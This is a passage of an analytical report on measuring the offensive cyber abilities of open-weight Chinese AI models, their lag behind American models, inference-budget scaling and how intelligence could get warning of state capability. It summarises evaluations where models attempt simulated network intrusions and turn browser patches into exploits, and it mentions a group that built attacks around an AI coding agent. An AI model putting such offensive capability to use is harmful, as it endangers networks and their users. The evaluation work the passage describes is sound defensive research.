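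The tester then needs hard tasks with checkable answers, preferably ones the model can't have seen in training. McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers per run and gave each task five runs with feedback and five without. One set of long runs also covers every smaller budget, because the tester records how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The extra tokens have to come from longer agent runs or more attempts, because changing the model's own settings isn't enough. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.2's successor, *GLM-5.3*, lists three levels of reasoning effort, and the highest is already the default.

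*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, provides figures for estimating the cost. Models got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In longer tests, 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table applies those prices to the 70 tasks and assumes that every attempt uses all 2.5 million tokens.

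| Budget per attempt | Total tokens | Cost with GLM-5.2 | Cost with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (usual) | 0.9 billion | $400 | $10 |
| 25 million (10 times) | 9 billion | $4,000 | $100 |
| 250 million (100 times) | 90 billion | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| 2.5 billion (1,000 times) | 900 billion | $400,000 | $10,000 |

A government could easily afford the last row, but it would have to wait for the results. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second and reads 50 tokens for each one it writes, a single attempt that uses 2.5 billion tokens takes about 11 days.

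A tester in a hurry could extrapolate from smaller budgets. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so the prediction is:

predicted success rate = measured rate + gain per tenfold increase × log10(larger budget ÷ measured budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the formula gives 48% at 500 million tokens and 66% at 5 billion.

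The formula assumes gains continue at the same rate, but they often don't. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. An analyst extrapolating from the first ten steps would have expected the two models to finish about equal. AISI still lists as an open question whether runs using little compute can predict the results of runs using much more.

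### How far behind Chinese open models are

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, when it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025, it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

| Tester and date | Chinese model | Token budget | Score | Leading US score | Estimated lag |
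|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 million, weighted | 32% of hacking challenges | 71% | 8 months overall |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 1 million, weighted | 39% of hacking challenges | 71% | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 100 million | Step 11 of 32 in The Last Ones | Step 28.5 | 4 to 7 months in cyber |
| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 100 million | Step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones | Step 28.5 | Not estimated |

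CAISI's token budgets allow more tokens than their stated size because input tokens count for less than output tokens. CAISI counts each output token in full and each new input token at 23%, then adds 2% for every input token, whether new or reread. If an agent reads 50 tokens for each one it writes, and one of those 50 is new, a budget of a million weighted tokens covers about 23 million actual tokens.

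Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro 8 months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been an average of 4 months behind since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of about 2 months. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, or the questions may have ended up in the training data, so private tests are probably the better guide.

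It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI estimated the lag in cyber at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the overall lag at about 3 months in October 2025, slightly less than its later figure of 4 months. It puts the lag in cyber at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

That last estimate concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes the improvement to post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Ordinary testing found this gain, which a search for new large pre-training runs would have missed.

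### Making up the lag with more inference

A lag measured at equal inference budgets is weak evidence of how far behind a state would be if it could use a much larger budget. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. If each run has an independent 10% chance of success, a state would need 9 to 12 runs with Kimi K3 to have a 60 to 70% chance of at least one success, so about ten times the inference compute would make up for the weaker model.

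One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, since the true rate could be under 1% or over 40%. The simulation also has no defenders, who in a real network might notice the first failed attempt. On a test of developing attacks on the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20, a gap that repeated attempts might never close.

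AISI's time estimates support the same conclusion as the Kimi K3 calculation. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of cyber task that the best models can handle has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The six- or sevenfold gain from raising the budget to 50 million tokens therefore equals about a year of progress at 2.5 million. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same American models at both budgets, so they seem to gain about as much as those models from a larger budget. A state using a model that is 4 to 7 months behind could therefore give it 50 million tokens and exceed what the best American model does with 2.5 million, though it would still trail that model at equal budgets.

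### What testers can't measure

A test shows what one model can do with the tester's methods, which sets a minimum for what a state can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that getting the gains from larger inference budgets took no special technical skill, so a state could surely get them too.

The state may have better agent software than the testers. AISI says it didn't optimize its setup for the Chinese models and probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI also can't tell whether models stall in The Last Ones because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. If they lose track of the plan, a state with a better way to manage an agent's history might get much further with the same weights.

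A low token cap can hide improvements, but raising it can make a test too easy. AISI says that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed so often on its short tasks that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Testers who want to use 1,000 times the budget will need harder tasks.

The more serious gap is models that outsiders haven't seen. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good unreleased models. That is a reasonable guess, but testing public models can't confirm or refute it.

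### Results in the world

If a state uses a new ability, the effects may become visible. According to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was making cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. One measurable sign is the time between a security fix's publication and the first attack on people who haven't installed it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases.

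At that price, criminals can do it too. Faster attacks would show that someone is using AI well, but not that a state has a large program. Even a proven state attack wouldn't reveal much about the state's own models, because it could have used another country's. The Chinese group that built its system around Claude Code in 2025 used an American model. A burst of attacks through previously unknown flaws might be stronger evidence, though the attackers could have bought the flaws or saved them up for years. In every case the warning comes after the state has the ability, possibly months after if victims don't notice the intrusion.

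Sudden scientific output is a biased sign, because a government would publish a famous proof for prestige and keep a broken cipher secret. The attack on HAWK is public because Anthropic chose to announce it. Checking results also takes time, and the AES attack took nearly a month to check. Researchers who publish a surprising result may also have used a foreign company's model, in which case the result did not depend on their own country's chips.

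A state that secretly broke a cipher might stop using it, so an abrupt, unexplained change in a government's encryption would deserve attention. But replacing encryption can take years, and many governments are already replacing theirs to prepare for quantum computers.

A halt in publication can give a much earlier warning. In 1942, three years before the first American atomic test, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on an atomic bomb. Such a halt is harder to interpret in AI, where companies keep methods secret for commercial reasons and hire researchers away from universities. It would be a stronger sign if several academic cryptographers who had published regularly all stopped at once. But no expert in the field guided the HAWK attack, so a state might not have to recruit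 anyone whose silence would be noticed.

### What people and documents could settle

A human source inside a program or an intercepted order to a cloud company could reveal which problems the agents work on, how many tokens each problem gets and whether the work has succeeded. An analyst could learn from a single work order whether the chips at Horinger were being used to answer chatbot questions or to attempt break-ins.

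A source may know only part of the program, exaggerate, or pass on information meant to deceive. A small program that relies on AI agents also employs few people and produces few messages, so there are fewer people to recruit and less to intercept.

Company disclosures are easier to get. Z.ai revealed that GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2. It also warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so investors can see its accounts, including its 2025 revenue of $105 million. These disclosures would not reveal work for an intelligence agency, and companies have reasons to make their models look good, as DeepSeek's two-month lag suggests.

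American companies' own records are another source of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with Claude to train their models. If the accusation is right, Anthropic detected a transfer of ability that satellite images could not have shown.

### The report that rivals had closed in

Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in June 2026, the same week as the Five Eyes warning, reported that China and Japan had come closer to the best American models "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated." If true, that would be a failure of warning. But the article relies on unnamed officials and doesn't identify an agency or cite an earlier forecast, so readers can't check what the agencies had expected.

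The article's public evidence is mixed. For China, it cites Anthropic's accusation and GLM-5.2's high position on two public rankings, one of which placed it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's tests a few weeks later showed a wider gap. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hacking challenges and scored 42% on a private software test, compared with 71% and 78% for GPT-5.5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had also described GLM-5.2 as matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic abilities, but Opus 4.8 scored 61% on the software test.

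The article's evidence for Japan is a claim by the company Sakana AI that its Fugu Ultra system performs as well as Anthropic's Mythos by switching between publicly available models. This is the article's closest example to test-time scaling, since the gain would come from how the system uses existing models. But the claim comes from the system's vendor, and the models include American ones.

AISI's tests support the idea that the gap in cyber had narrowed, perhaps by two or three months. They don't show that inference was the reason, since GLM-5.2 was a new model. Later events also give some support to the older, more cautious view. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted that estimate with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.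 But a week after the release, AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind in cyber, and Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months is within Amodei's range.

### How much notice each source gives

The table compares how long before a state could use a new ability each kind of evidence might appear.

| Evidence | When it first appears | Notice before the state can use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| New large data center | When workers clear the land | About 20 months at Horinger |
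| Training run of 10^27 FLOP | In the first weeks of the run | About 3 to 5 months |
| The same ability in an American model | When the American developer tests it | About 4 to 8 months, if the recent lag persists |
| Company disclosure | At or shortly before release | Two weeks for GLM-5.3's weights, but none if the state had earlier access |
| Test of a released Chinese model | A week after release for Kimi K3, nine to eleven weeks for GLM-5.3 | None, if the state starts at once |
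| Attacks or other results | After the state acts | None |
| Human source or intercept | At any stage, or never | From years to none |

The first two rows don't apply to a state that gives an existing model a larger budget on chips it already has. A project like the HAWK attack takes 60 hours, so even a source who reported it on the first day would give little more than two days' notice. Most of the useful warning must come before the project starts, either from someone who knows the plan or from tests that show what the available models could do.

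American models give the longest warning of this kind, and AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. It cautions that the lag could be longer if Chinese developers don't repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Defenders could also have much less time if developers test their own models only at small budgets. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens per task would miss an ability that an American model shows only at 50 million, and the first sign of that ability might then come from a foreign state that paid for the extra tokens.
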